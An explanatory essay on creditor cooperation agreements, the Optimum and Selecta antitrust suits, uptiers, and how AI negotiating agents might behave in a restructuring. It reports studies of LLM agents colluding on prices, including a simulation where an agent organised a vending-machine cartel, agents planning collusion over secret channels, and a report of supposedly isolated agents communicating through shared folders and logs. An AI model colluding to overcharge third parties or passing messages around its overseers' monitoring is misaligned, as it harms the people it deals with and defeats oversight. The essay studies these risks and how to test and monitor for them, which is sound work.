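A cooperation agreement, or co-op, is a contract binding a group of creditors to negotiate only as a bloc. Creditors sign one largely because they fear each other. If a firm can offer creditor A a liability management exercise that moves A's debt ahead of creditor B's, and can offer B the reverse, each has a reason to accept first. In 2024, lenders to Optimum Communications, an American cable company then called Altice USA, prepared to sign a co-op because they feared the company would move assets out of their reach, according to The Star's *Altice USA alleges ‘illegal cartel’ among creditors* (2025).

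Debtwire's *Optimum Communications claims its creditors control leveraged finance market in antitrust attack* describes the usual terms, which are strict. No member may deal with the company alone. The group decides by a supermajority, typically two thirds, and its decisions bind members who voted no. Members may sell their debt only to a buyer who joins, and any debt they buy later falls under the agreement automatically. If a member breaks these rules, the others can sue for damages or ask a court to undo the trade.

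Suppose A, B and C all sign a cooperation agreement and vote in proportion to the debt they hold. A and B together hold 80%, so they can accept a deal on C's behalf. This applies even in a workout, which has no binding vote of its own and where C could otherwise have refused. C gives up its chance of full payment, and what it gets in return depends on whether the agreement promises equal treatment. If only A and B sign, A holds 56% of the group's debt and still needs B's consent, so neither can make a separate deal.

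Members don't all get the same terms. A steering committee of large creditors usually runs the talks, and those who join later may be placed in a second or third tier, which lets the committee collect extra fees for its work. A restructuring lawyer quoted by Alternative Credit Investor warns that an outer-tier member is accepting "any and all value" the committee decides to include in those fees. Advisers may also seek large fees. Optimum says its lenders' financial adviser, PJT Partners, wanted the company to pay it $200,000 a month, $15 million on completion and a discretionary $5 million.

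Optimum also accuses co-ops of setting artificial deadlines for joining. A human adviser might recognise this as a sales tactic, while an agent could accept the deadline as real. C's owner should not delegate the decision to join, because joining hands over most of the agent's later decisions.

Co-ops have spread quickly, and some have changed purpose. Optimum counted 45 new ones in the United States in 2024, up from an average of four a year from 2018 to 2023. Barefoot, Kessler and colleagues (2026), in *LME Litigation in Focus*, distinguish defensive co-ops, which form to frustrate a company's proposed deal, from offensive ones, which form to get the majority a better outcome.

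The leading example of an offensive co-op involved Selecta, a Swiss vending-machine company. In 2025 a group of its noteholders made a deal with the company that gave the excluded holders discounted, lower-ranking notes. The excluded holders could exchange these for better notes only by giving up core payment protections, for 12 months according to Harrow and Gillespie's *Selecta* (2025). Whether such a deal is fair to the minority is a separate question from whether the pact behind it broke competition law.

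### The cartel lawsuits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing between rivals, as illegal per se, which means without proof of harm. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition in a defined market against the benefits. A successful plaintiff collects three times its damages.

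Selecta's excluded noteholders sued in October 2025. They argue that the co-op was illegal per se or, failing that, under a "quick-look" analysis, a shortened version of the rule of reason (Cadwalader). They want more than the face value of their notes, according to Qureshi. Optimum sued its lenders a month later. Swissinfo calls that suit the first challenge to a co-op by a borrower.

Optimum alleges that the co-op's members hold 99% of its loans and bonds and control about 88% of the leveraged-finance market, which lends to companies that already carry a lot of debt. It says they agreed not to refinance its debt or lend it new money unless two thirds of the group consented. It also says the resulting shortage of willing lenders added about two percentage points to the interest rate when it borrowed $1 billion in July 2025 against some of its New York network. That would be roughly $20 million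 a year. Optimum had not seen the co-op agreement when it sued, so some of its account of the terms is guesswork.

The lenders replied in February 2026 that competition law doesn't apply when creditors renegotiate with a debtor. Their best precedent is *Sharon Steel*, a 1982 decision in which the Second Circuit observed that creditors who jointly hold off on collecting can give a debtor a chance to survive. *Antitrust Challenges to Cooperation Agreements* (Ellis and Dayton, 2026) explains the reasoning in such cases, which is that lenders compete when they make the loan and afterwards are only enforcing it. The lenders also dispute Optimum's definition of the market. *Cooperation, Not a Cartel* (Cooper, O'Neal and Brody, 2025) points out that the $1 billion loan is evidence of other sources of credit. It adds that borrowers who tried to ban cooperation agreements in their loan contracts generally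 couldn't find lenders willing to accept the ban.

Financial trade groups supported the lenders in March, telling the judge that cooperation agreements preserve value for borrowers as well as creditors (MLex, *Financial groups say cooperation agreements should not fall under US antitrust scrutiny*, 2026).

The lenders' argument looks stronger for existing debt than for new loans. In *Catalano* (1980), the Supreme Court held that an agreement among beer wholesalers to stop selling to shops on credit was illegal per se. Ellis and Dayton note that even Optimum's lenders acknowledge Supreme Court precedent that might allow some claims against creditors who keep a debtor from getting new credit. A and B therefore run little risk if they jointly refuse to reduce what the firm already owes them, but much more if they agree on what to charge for a new loan.

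By early December 2026, no ruling had been reported on whether either cooperation agreement was legal. In February, Judge Jeannette Vargas refused to pause evidence-gathering in the Optimum case while she considers whether to dismiss the case (Bloomberg Law's *Altice Suit Against Lenders to Proceed Pending Dismissal Request* (2026)). Octus reported that Optimum then amended its complaint to accuse the lenders of forcing its law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, to withdraw from the debt talks. The lenders deny this, according to Law360's *Optimum Communications, Inc. et al v. Apollo Capital Management, L.P. et al*. In March, Selecta and its majority noteholders asked a judge to dismiss the antitrust suit against them (Bloomberg Law's *Selecta, Majority Lenders Ask Judge to Toss Antitrust Suit* (2026)), and the excluded holders have filed their opposition (CreditSights' *Selecta*).

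Cooper and colleagues predicted that Optimum and its lenders would probably agree on a restructuring before the lawsuit ended, and that may well happen. In October the company was close to handing control to lenders including Apollo, Oaktree and JPMorgan Chase, in a deal that would also settle litigation (Hearn (2026), in *Debt-Plagued ISP Optimum Close to Handing the Keys to Lenders, Resolving Litigation*). But creditors had sued Optimum in September, alleging that it improperly transferred billions of dollars in assets, roughly what they had feared in 2024. On 1 December Optimum skipped a $76 million interest payment to leave itself more room in the talks, after skipping about $102.5 million in November (Hooke (2026), in *Optimum risks default after missing a $76 million payment*).

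Barefoot and colleagues think both antitrust suits are unlikely to succeed. Debtwire's analysts think Optimum has alleged enough to proceed, but that a win would be groundbreaking. Optimum's lenders are an unusually large group, so a ruling against them might mean very little for a co-op of two creditors owed 80.

### A loan of 10

Suppose the firm in the example must borrow 10 to keep trading until the deal closes, and will repay that loan before anything else. The old creditors would be left with the 70 if the lender charged a fair fee of 4%. A and B both offer to lend, and the firm expects them to compete.

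If the fee is 9%, the extra 0.5 comes from the 70, with A bearing 0.225, B 0.175 and C 0.1. The table shows each creditor's gain or loss compared with a fee of 4%, counting both the fee it collects and the fee it helps to pay.

| Result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B compete, and the fee is 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B lend 5 each at 9% | +0.025 | +0.075 | −0.1 |
| A bids just under 9% and lends all 10 | +0.275 | −0.175 | −0.1 |
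| B bids just under 9% and lends all 10 | −0.225 | +0.325 | −0.1 |

Fixing the fee moves 0.5 from all the creditors to the two lenders, A and B, but A and B pay most of that themselves. Together they gain only 0.1, which comes from C. Each could gain another 0.25 by breaking the agreement and slightly undercutting the other.

They could gain more by coordinating when somebody else bears the whole cost. For example, if they hold down their bids for C's claim and one of them buys it for 8 instead of 9, C loses 1.

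### Four ways two agents could arrive at 9%

A and B's owners might decide to lend together and tell the borrowing firm so. Lenders often share loans, and competition law generally accepts restrictions that a genuine joint project needs. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, contrasts these "ancillary" restraints with "naked" ones, which are unrelated to the group's purpose. A single fee for a joint loan is ancillary. If A and B send separate bids after privately agreeing which will win, that is bid rigging, and their owners' approval makes it worse. The rigged bids make the borrowing firm think it already has competing offers, so it may not look for another lender, as it could if it knew the bid was joint.

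Bankruptcy law can prohibit an excessive fee even if competition law doesn't. In the ConvergeOne case, the majority lenders reserved discounted shares in the restructured company for themselves, along with a 10% premium for guaranteeing the share sale, without any bidding. In September 2025 a federal district court in Texas held that this arrangement broke the rule requiring equal treatment within a class, and the majority later let the excluded lenders take part. The judge stressed that the guarantee was not an independent chance to put in new money. A real loan of 10 would therefore be easier to defend, especially after an open competition.

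A second possibility is that A's agent proposes that both stay at 9% and B's agent agrees, though neither owner wanted this. The owners' ignorance is unlikely to protect them. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld the company's conviction after a purchasing agent at its Portland hotel had disobeyed instructions by joining a boycott of suppliers. No court seems to have decided whether an AI agent counts as an employee for this purpose, but an owner who gives software the power to bid will struggle to argue that the bids were somebody else's. PYMNTS adds that the owner could face a separate dispute with its AI supplier over who should have prevented the agreement.

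The agents might also reach 9% without communicating. A's agent could predict that B's will quote 9% and decide that undercutting it would only start a price war. Section 1 requires an agreement, and in *Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can't establish one from parallel conduct alone. Courts look for something more, such as a bid that would make no sense unless the bidder knew what its rival would do. Agents' logs may give courts evidence they seldom get from people, since logs can record the reasoning behind a bid. But if a log shows that A's agent predicted B's bid and matched it, that decision is probably lawful, even though C loses the same 0.1 as it would from collusion.

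Finally, both agents might run on the same model, or both creditors might take advice from the same platform. The law on shared pricing software is developing quickly, mostly in cases about hotels and rent. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a challenge to Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software. The hotels were free to ignore its recommendations, and the claim before the court didn't depend on the software sharing their confidential data. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, did concern such data, and in a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using rivals' current private data to set rents.

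Two agents that only share a model look more like the hotels than like RealPage, but the reverse is true of a platform that sees both creditors' files and suggests a fee to each. Homeowners in Tennessee have brought a similar case over mortgages, accusing lenders and software companies of fixing prices together. In July 2026 the defendants were again asking the court to dismiss it (Monterose (2026), in *Lenders, Tech Cos. Seek Exit From Antitrust Suit*).

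The law is less clear when a platform suggests 9% and both agents silently comply. In *Eturas* (2016), the European Union's top court considered a travel-booking system that had sent agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have joined the scheme unless they distanced themselves from it. It is an open question whether a creditor "knows" of a message that only its agent has read.

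### What pricing experiments have found

Simple programs learned to avoid price competition before language models were good at it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested programs that learned by trial and error to set prices against each other. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. With two sellers, profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When one program was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then returned to the old prices.

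That took hundreds of thousands of rounds. It also depended on the number of sellers and how heavily the programs weighted future profit. In the main setting, the profit measure was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. The programs normally valued the next round's profit at 95% of the current round's. Lowering this to 35% reduced the measure to about 16%.

Language models needed much less practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. They tried two sets of instructions, neither of which mentioned collusion. One told the agents to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, and the other reminded them that lower prices usually bring more sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both, but they were clearly higher under the first.

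Later studies gave the agents more ways to collude. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin, Ojha and colleagues let agents choose how much of each of several products to supply. The agents tended to divide the market by specialising in different products. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues studied AI sellers in an auction where buyers and sellers both post prices. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and their tendency to collude also varied with the model and with pressure from people in authority.

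Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, published perhaps the plainest example of agents colluding in February 2026. Several models ran competing vending machines in a simulation and could email each other. The company told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The agent persuaded all three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, although nobody had suggested a cartel. Telling a creditor's agent to "maximise C's recovery by any means" would be fairly similar.

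Telling agents not to collude may achieve little. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which competing agents chose how much to produce, with 90 runs under each condition. Severe collusion appeared in half the runs with no rules, and adding a written prohibition to the agents' instructions produced no reliable improvement. When a separate system monitored the agents and imposed penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

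Other results suggest that collusion between agents is fragile. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that matched agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one agent was more patient than the other, and to 7% when one had better data. Adding competitors also broke up the collusion, but pairing a large model with a smaller one didn't. In *Colosseum* (2026), Nakamura and colleagues gave some agents in a team a secret channel. Most models showed some tendency to collude, but agents often planned collusion in their messages without carrying it out, so a suspicious transcript doesn't prove that anyone paid more.

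### Why identical agents can raise the fee without colluding

Suppose an agent, running on its own, quotes a fee of 9% in 60% of trials and 4% in the rest. The firm asks two such agents for bids and takes the lower one. If their quotes are independent, the firm pays 9% only when both agents quote it, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The average fee is then 5.8%.

Now suppose both agents run on the same model with nearly the same instructions, and their bids always match. The firm pays 9% in 60% of cases, and the average fee rises to 7%, because the second bid never offers the firm a lower fee. Neither agent has started bidding higher or sent a message, and a test of either one alone would find no change.

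*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) is a theoretical study of how collusion can develop over a longer period between two sellers that rely on the same model. If the model's answers are consistent enough and its developer keeps retraining it on the results, high prices can sustain themselves. Companies usually want consistent answers, so the settings they choose for reliability can make this outcome more likely.

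Using a different company's model helps, though perhaps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

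### How much of this carries over to one dispute

No published experiment seems to have made agents compete to lend to a debtor whose old debts they also own. The pricing studies are the nearest evidence, but most of the differences between them and the loan of 10 make silent collusion less likely in the loan. A and B might each bid three times rather than 300. In the last round neither can punish the other for undercutting, so either could undercut to gain the extra 0.25. A and B also differ in patience and information, and such differences weakened collusion in Keppo and colleagues' experiments. A is a fund that may sell within months, while B is a bank that has probably known the firm for years.

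The agents can make an explicit deal in two messages, without hundreds of rounds. A and B can hardly ban messages, because their agents have a lawful reason to discuss the plan, and a conversation about the voting timetable can turn into one about the fee without anybody noticing. The two creditors may also meet again in later cases. If A's agent lets B's have this loan and expects the next one in return, someone reviewing only this case would miss the bargain.

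Correlated bids don't depend on repetition. For a single loan, the firm should worry more about two agents that reason similarly, or that quickly agree in writing, than about the slow learning that Calvano and colleagues described.

### Testing the bids

A fee of 9% might be legitimate, because lending to a failing firm is risky and A and B may each have priced that risk correctly. The firm can investigate by having a neutral tester rerun the loan talks from the same files, changing one thing at a time and running each version perhaps 40 times.

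| Change | If the fee falls | If it stays near 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Replace B's agent with a model from another provider | The original agents were probably too alike, or cooperated because they were alike | Both models may share a habit, or 9% may be fair |
| Remove the channel between the agents | Messages were holding the fee up | Look for a shared model, shared data or a real risk |
| Reword the instructions without changing the facts | The wording was driving the fee, at least partly | The figure is more likely to reflect the firm's risk |
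| Compare the terms with an outside lender's quote | A and B were overcharging, whatever the reason | The fee is probably the market price |

The fall in the last row means the outside quote is lower. The comparison has to include the fee, the interest rate, the security and any right to control the firm.

If fees vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, 40 runs of each version give a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points for the difference. A drop from 9% to 5% would then be clear, but a drop of half a point could easily be luck. A tester replacing an agent should choose a model from a different provider rather than a smaller version of the same model. A good way to reword the instructions is to remove any sentence about protecting profits and state plainly what the lender earns if it wins the loan.

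A and B may refuse to hand over their agents' files, which contain their walk-away points and much else. The firm could require bidders to accept reruns by a neutral tester, but with only two lenders it may be unable to insist. It can get an outside quote more cheaply and without anyone's permission. Even if the outsider never lends, A and B have to allow for a competitor that can win with a lower fee without losing anything on old claims.

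### Keeping the loan apart from the plan

A written ban on collusion is worth having, at least to show a court what the creditor wanted, but removing the opportunity to collude is better. A can use one agent to discuss the plan with B and another, which can communicate only with the firm, to bid for the loan. The two creditors' bidding agents then submit sealed offers at the same time. If A and B want to lend jointly, they should decide that themselves, through lawyers, and tell the firm before it asks for bids.

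Someone has to check that the channel between the agents is closed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from each other had been communicating. Shared folders, comments in draft agreements and a common project log can all carry messages, so any log used to monitor the agents should cover everything they can write to.

Some signs of collusion are the same ones investigators look for in rigged construction bids. The losing bidder's offer may be oddly careless, or contain the same unusual figure or phrase as the winner's. B may lose and then buy half the loan from A a week later. Or the two may take turns, with A winning this loan and B winning the right to buy the firm's warehouse unopposed. If B's agent can't show how it calculated its 9% and says only that lenders usually charge about that much, the firm should ask for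 another quote before it signs.

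## Protecting creditors with a weaker agent or a weaker position

C could lose most of its 14 even if nobody colludes or learns its secrets. Its position may be weak because its contract allows A and B to push its claim down the ranking, or its agent may be weak and accept 10 from a counterpart that would have paid 14. C needs both a strong contract and a capable agent, because an agent can't enforce a right that the contract doesn't contain, and it can undo much of a strong contract's protection by agreeing to amend it.

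### How a majority moves ahead of a minority

So far C has held unpaid invoices. Suppose instead that all three creditors lent to the firm under one loan agreement, and that lenders holding more than half of the debt can change most of its terms. In an uptier, one form of liability management exercise, some lenders move their loans ahead of the others'. If A and B did this to C, it would go roughly as follows:

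1. A and B, with 80% of the debt, vote to let the firm take on new debt that ranks ahead of the existing loans.
2. The firm gives A and B this new debt in exchange for their old loans. They usually lend some fresh money as well, which is what the firm wants from the deal.
3. Just before the exchange, A and B vote to delete most of the promises that protected the old loans.
4. C still has a loan of 20 with the same interest rate and due date, but A and B's 80 now comes first.

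A and B then take all 70, or 87.5 cents on the dollar. A gets 39.4 instead of 31.5, B gets 30.6 instead of 24.5, and C gets nothing instead of 14. If the deal doesn't save the firm and its assets sell for only 40, A and B get all of it, instead of the 32 they would have received under equal ranking. They gain either way, so they can want the deal even if they don't expect the firm to recover.

The other common form is the drop-down. The firm moves valuable assets into a subsidiary that C's loan agreement doesn't cover, then has the subsidiary borrow against them from the lenders the firm prefers.

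C's invoices would be even easier to outrank. They contain no promise about ranking, so the firm could give A and B security over its assets. If the firm files for bankruptcy within 90 days of doing so, the court can usually undo security given for old debts. A and B would therefore try to delay a bankruptcy filing until the 90 days have passed.

### What the courts have allowed

The exchange in step 2 usually conflicts with a pro rata sharing clause, which requires lenders to share payments in proportion to their loans. A majority normally can't delete this clause without the consent of every lender it affects, so majorities look for an exception.

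The mattress maker Serta Simmons had a loan agreement that let it buy back loans through an "open market purchase" without treating lenders equally. In June 2020, Serta privately agreed with a majority of its lenders that they would lend it $200 million and swap about $1.2 billion of old loans for about $875 million of new ones that ranked ahead of the other lenders' loans. Some of the excluded lenders had earlier offered Serta a deal that would have favoured them.

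On 31 December 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled that Serta's private deal with lenders it chose was not an open market purchase, because the phrase meant buying loans on the market where they ordinarily trade. On the same day a New York appeals court reached the opposite result for Mitel, a telecoms company whose agreement allowed purchases without requiring an open market. Barefoot and colleagues quote the court's view that the excluded lenders were "sophisticated parties" who could have prohibited such amendments but did not.

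A few words in a contract therefore decided whether hundreds of millions of dollars changed hands. C's agent should find the equivalent words before it makes an offer.

Even a creditor with enough votes to block a change may not be protected. In 2022 Incora, which distributes aircraft parts, wanted to release the security behind some of its notes, which required consent from holders of two thirds of them. Its allies held too few, so the company issued them more notes, and they then voted yes. A bankruptcy judge ruled for the excluded holders, but in December 2025 a district court rejected the judge's reading of the contract. According to Barefoot and colleagues, the district court relied on the contract's precise language rather than a more holistic reading. If C held 34 of 100 notes and A and B held the other 66, the company could defeat C's veto by issuing 2 new notes to A and B, who would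 then hold 68 of 102, or two thirds.

The lenders who win can now end up owing money. In July 2026 the bankruptcy court in Houston held the lenders who joined Serta's deal liable for about $261 million, plus 9% annual interest since June 2020. Jones Day's *Houston Bankruptcy Court Holds Participating Lenders Liable for Approximately $400 Million* (2026) calls this the first decision to impose significant monetary liability on asset managers for taking part in such a deal. The liability is several, so each lender owes only its own share.

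On the same terms, C would collect its 14 plus about 7.6 in interest after six years, but a supplier that can't meet its payroll in March won't survive that long without the money.

The threat of lawsuits may already be changing behaviour. 9fin's *Q1 2026 LME update* (2026) counted 11 completed deals in the first quarter, found that aggressive uptiers and drop-downs were becoming less common, and described the new deals as gentler. These findings cover only one quarter, and a fund's agent that compares expected profits will return to the aggressive deals wherever the contract makes them safe.

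### How these deals turn out

The Moody's averages given earlier were 14 cents on the dollar for lenders who lost one of these fights and 57 cents for senior lenders where there was no such deal. They come from a note that Alternative Credit Investor cites without giving the number of companies or the period covered.

The same article reports that over 80% of 89 transactions defaulted within 36 months and credits the University of Oxford for the figure. It comes from *Liability Management's Limited Runway* (Roe and Rotaru, 2026), which examined only coercive deals that did not treat lenders pro rata. Roe teaches at Harvard, and Rotaru is a research fellow there and a doctoral candidate at Oxford.

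In their own summary for ECGI, a corporate governance research network, they report that only 22% of the borrowers had avoided both bankruptcy and another default after two years. After three years, only 7% had avoided both, and 71% had filed for bankruptcy. The "over 80%" failure rate in circulation is closer to the two-year rate of 78% than to the three-year rate of 93%, so it may come from an earlier draft or a narrower definition of failure.

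In *Liability Management 2026*, Feltman, Kleinhaus and colleagues (2026), who are lawyers at Wachtell Lipton, attribute the 80% figure to the Financial Times. They object that the successes are real, and their examples include the used-car dealer Carvana and the telecoms company Lumen.

Broader samples give much lower failure rates. CreditSights' *U.S. Liability Management Transactions* counted 33 bankruptcies from 148 deals up to the third quarter of 2025, or 22%. Bloomberg Law's *Distressed-Debt Deals Often End in ‘Hard Default,’ Moody’s Warns* (2026) reports a Moody's Analytics study of roughly 1,200 borrowers, about a quarter of which went bankrupt or missed a payment after a distressed exchange. CreditSights counts only bankruptcies, and some of its deals were too recent to have had much time to fail. The Moody's sample includes ordinary amendments as well as coercive deals.

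The coercive deals are the relevant ones for C. If most of those firms fail again, an uptier mainly determines who is repaid first the next time. C's agent should be very sceptical if A and B offer it a low-ranking note and promise that the firm will recover.

### Why no division of the 70 is safe

Any two of the three creditors hold more than half of the debt, so any two could leave out the third. The table shows what each creditor would get if the pair shared in proportion to their claims and the third took whatever remained.

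| Who makes the deal | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 39.4 | 30.6 | 0 |
| A and C | 45 | 5 | 20 |
| B and C | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| All three, on equal terms | 31.5 | 24.5 | 14 |

A division is safe only if no pair could get more by excluding the other creditor. A and B would need at least 70 between them, A and C at least 65, and B and C at least 55. These minimums add up to 190. Each creditor belongs to two pairs, so satisfying every pair would take half of that, or 95. The firm is worth only 70, so no division is safe. Game theorists call this an empty core. With these claims, the core stays empty until the firm is worth 100 and can pay everybody in full.

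C has the smallest claim, so A and B should each want it as a partner. Either one recovers in full by joining with C, but if A and B join together, they recover only 87.5 cents on the dollar.

Suppose A and B have drafted a deal that gives C nothing. C's agent can offer B a deal that pays both B and C in full, which raises B's share from 30.6 to 35 and leaves A with 15. A can win B back only by offering more than the 35 the firm owes B, so it might offer 36, call the extra 1 a fee, and keep 34. C then offers A its full 45, which leaves B with 5. B then offers C 21, and so on. Without such fees, the sequence could stop once B and C had both secured full payment, but fees are a normal part of these deals.

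Human creditors also counter each other's deals with rival offers, as they did at Serta, but their lawyers need days for each draft. AI agents could write one in minutes. If the agents can bind their principals at once, the first pair to agree wins, so every agent has a reason to find a partner before anyone works out a deal that is fair to all three creditors. If no agreement binds until a deadline, the agents will keep breaking up each other's deals, and the result may depend on whose message arrives last. The firm also has to sign, so it can play the pairs against each other to get more new money or easier terms.

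If each pair were equally likely to win, C would get 13.3 on average, almost as much as under equal treatment. But it would have a one-in-three chance of getting nothing, which a large fund could absorb but a small supplier couldn't. C can also lose a decent position in the contract because its agent is slow, for example if it checks for messages only once a day. If A and B close first half of the time as a result, C's average falls to 10, and if they close first 80% of the time, it falls to 4.

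The voting threshold matters as much as speed. If amendments need two thirds, A and C fall just short with 65% and B and C have only 55%, so only A and B can make a deal, and they don't need C. Here a two-thirds rule protects the smallest creditor less than a simple majority would, even though it is stricter. A threshold above 80% would protect C because A and B would need its vote.

B and C can stop the loop by agreeing early that neither will sign a deal that pays any creditor less than its proportional share. A, with its 45%, then can't assemble a majority for such a deal. Cooperation agreements can serve this purpose when they guarantee equal treatment. B and C would each give up the chance of full payment to avoid being the one left out. They would have to sign before A makes either of them a better offer, which might leave very little time when AI agents are negotiating.

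This is theory, and no published experiment seems to have tested it with agents negotiating over a debtor's assets. Agents that avoid confrontation might agree to equal shares immediately, because 70 cents each is an obvious split.

### What a better agent is worth

In *Project Deal*, Anthropic's December 2025 market for employees' belongings, the same folding bike sold for $65 through one AI agent and $38 through another, a difference that contract terms don't explain. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, only one of which was real. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Anthropic didn't tell the employees what it was varying until the end.

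For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku agent as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. Each difference was roughly 12% or 13% of the market's average price of about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both agents were Opus, though the items in the two groups may have differed.

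The employees with the weaker agent mostly couldn't tell that it was weaker. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated deals by Haiku agents at 4.06 and deals by Opus agents at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If people were equally likely to prefer either, 17 or more would favor Opus about one time in six.

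C's owner therefore shouldn't judge an agent by whether its deal feels fair. C can compare any offer with the 14 it would get under equal treatment, whereas those employees had no such benchmark because a lab-grown ruby has no obvious correct price.

The goods were cheap, the volunteers all came from one company, and either party could walk away from a sale without losing anything. Nothing suggests that a 12% gap would carry over to a claim of 20. Anthropic also sells the better model, although other researchers have found similar gaps. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had various models buy and sell for simulated consumers and found large differences in the deals they obtained. Some agents also overspent or accepted unreasonable terms, so a weak agent can do more harm than getting a poor price.

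Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested the same idea in September under more controlled conditions. Employees in six offices each gave away a book, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for another. They also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their preferences. Given two of the ten books, an agent picked the one its owner preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

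Anthropic considered that surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their owners. In a restructuring, the agent needs to know preferences that are harder to learn than which novel someone would like. If it doesn't know whether C would rather have 12 in March or 15 in three years, it can bargain skilfully for the wrong thing. C's owner can fix this by spending an afternoon writing the instructions and ranking sample offers.

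Anthropic then reran the book markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. Agents told to be tough did slightly better, according to ifeng.

*Agentic Interactions* suggests the opposite, based on an experiment in which people wrote the instructions for agents that bought and sold for them. Results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves, and they depended heavily on who had written the instructions. The two findings may be compatible, because telling an agent to be tough changes its tone, while a person who writes the whole brief also decides what to ask for and when to stop. If so, C could pay for the best model and still do badly because its owner wrote the brief hastily.

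### Agents that concede too much

Tests involving consumer debt come closest to showing how an agent behaves when it has to press someone for money, which selling books doesn't show. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, had 14 models negotiate for a lender with a simulated borrower in financial trouble over the discount, the first payment and the time to repay. The models recovered 87% to 96% of the debt on average, while two finance professionals doing the same tasks recovered 98.5%. The professionals' terms brought in the first quarter of the money in 17 days, while the models' terms took 21 to 51 days.

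Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' responses favor harmony and agreement too strongly. The firmer GPT-4o models came closest to the professionals on recovery, but their borrowers spent longer in severe financial difficulty. A creditor of a failing firm has the same problem, since terms the firm can't meet are worth less than they appear.

In the newer *DebtBench* test, described earlier, conceding didn't even reliably produce a deal. *Everyone is unique* reports that most models reached agreement in fewer than 75% of cases, and several, including Claude 4.0, in fewer than half. Models built for step-by-step reasoning did worse than general-purpose ones. GPT-4o reached agreement in 89% of cases, and a small model the researchers trained for debt collection performed about as well.

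C's owner should be careful with these results. The models date from 2024 and 2025, software played the borrowers, and two professionals make a small benchmark. The lender in each test was the stronger party, whereas C is the weaker one. An agent that concedes to a borrower in trouble may or may not concede even more to a large fund that can keep negotiating indefinitely. But the small trained model is encouraging because it suggests that C may not need the most expensive agent to get a competent one.

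### Whether a cheap agent would help C

A small supplier today often has no adviser. It gets a 200-page draft, can't afford a lawyer to read it, and either signs it or ignores it. For a few dollars, an AI agent could explain the draft to C and show that the offer is worth 10, while equal treatment would be worth 14. If C would otherwise have accepted 10, a mediocre agent that gets it 12 leaves it better off by 2, even if a better agent would have got 13.5.

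According to ifeng, Vaccaro, who led the MIT negotiation tournament, thinks capable models could give professional bargaining skills to people who have no time to learn them and can't afford to hire anyone. But Vaccaro warns that if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources, they could widen the existing gap.

The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect users to weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves. A busy supplier may well choose the agent that saves effort. A fund with 45 at stake will pay for quality, and can afford to spend more on its agent than C's whole claim is worth.

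When bargaining is expensive, small creditors sometimes do well because nobody bothers to bargain with them. A and B might pay a supplier's invoice of 0.1 in full, since getting the supplier to accept 70 cents on the dollar would save only 0.03, less than the lawyer would cost. AI agents remove that protection by making bargaining cheaper. Part of the savings from Walmart's chatbot, for instance, came from suppliers the company had not bargained with before.

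So cheap agents probably help a creditor of C's size, whose claim is already large enough for A and B to fight over. They could easily hurt creditors with tiny claims, who would need an agent just to keep what they used to get by being ignored.

### Safeguards and how A and B could get round them

A lender can ask for protection when it makes the loan. A "Serta blocker" requires each affected lender's consent before anyone moves its loan down the ranking. An omni-blocker forbids every kind of unequal deal. Octus estimates that senior lenders should be willing to give up about 0.6% a year in interest on a five-year loan to get one. On C's 20 that is 0.12 a year, which is worth paying if C thinks its chance of losing 14 this way is above about 0.9% a year. Octus says borrowers have mostly resisted these clauses except after a restructuring or a liability management exercise, so C's best chance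 to get one may be in the deal it is negotiating now.

C should also insist that nobody can delete or amend the clause without C's consent, and C's agent should have no authority to give that consent. Octus' *Atalian Pro Rata or Non Pro Rata That Is the Question* describes a deal at Atalian, a French facilities-services company, that might remove the Serta blocker and so let the majority move ahead of other creditors in a later transaction.

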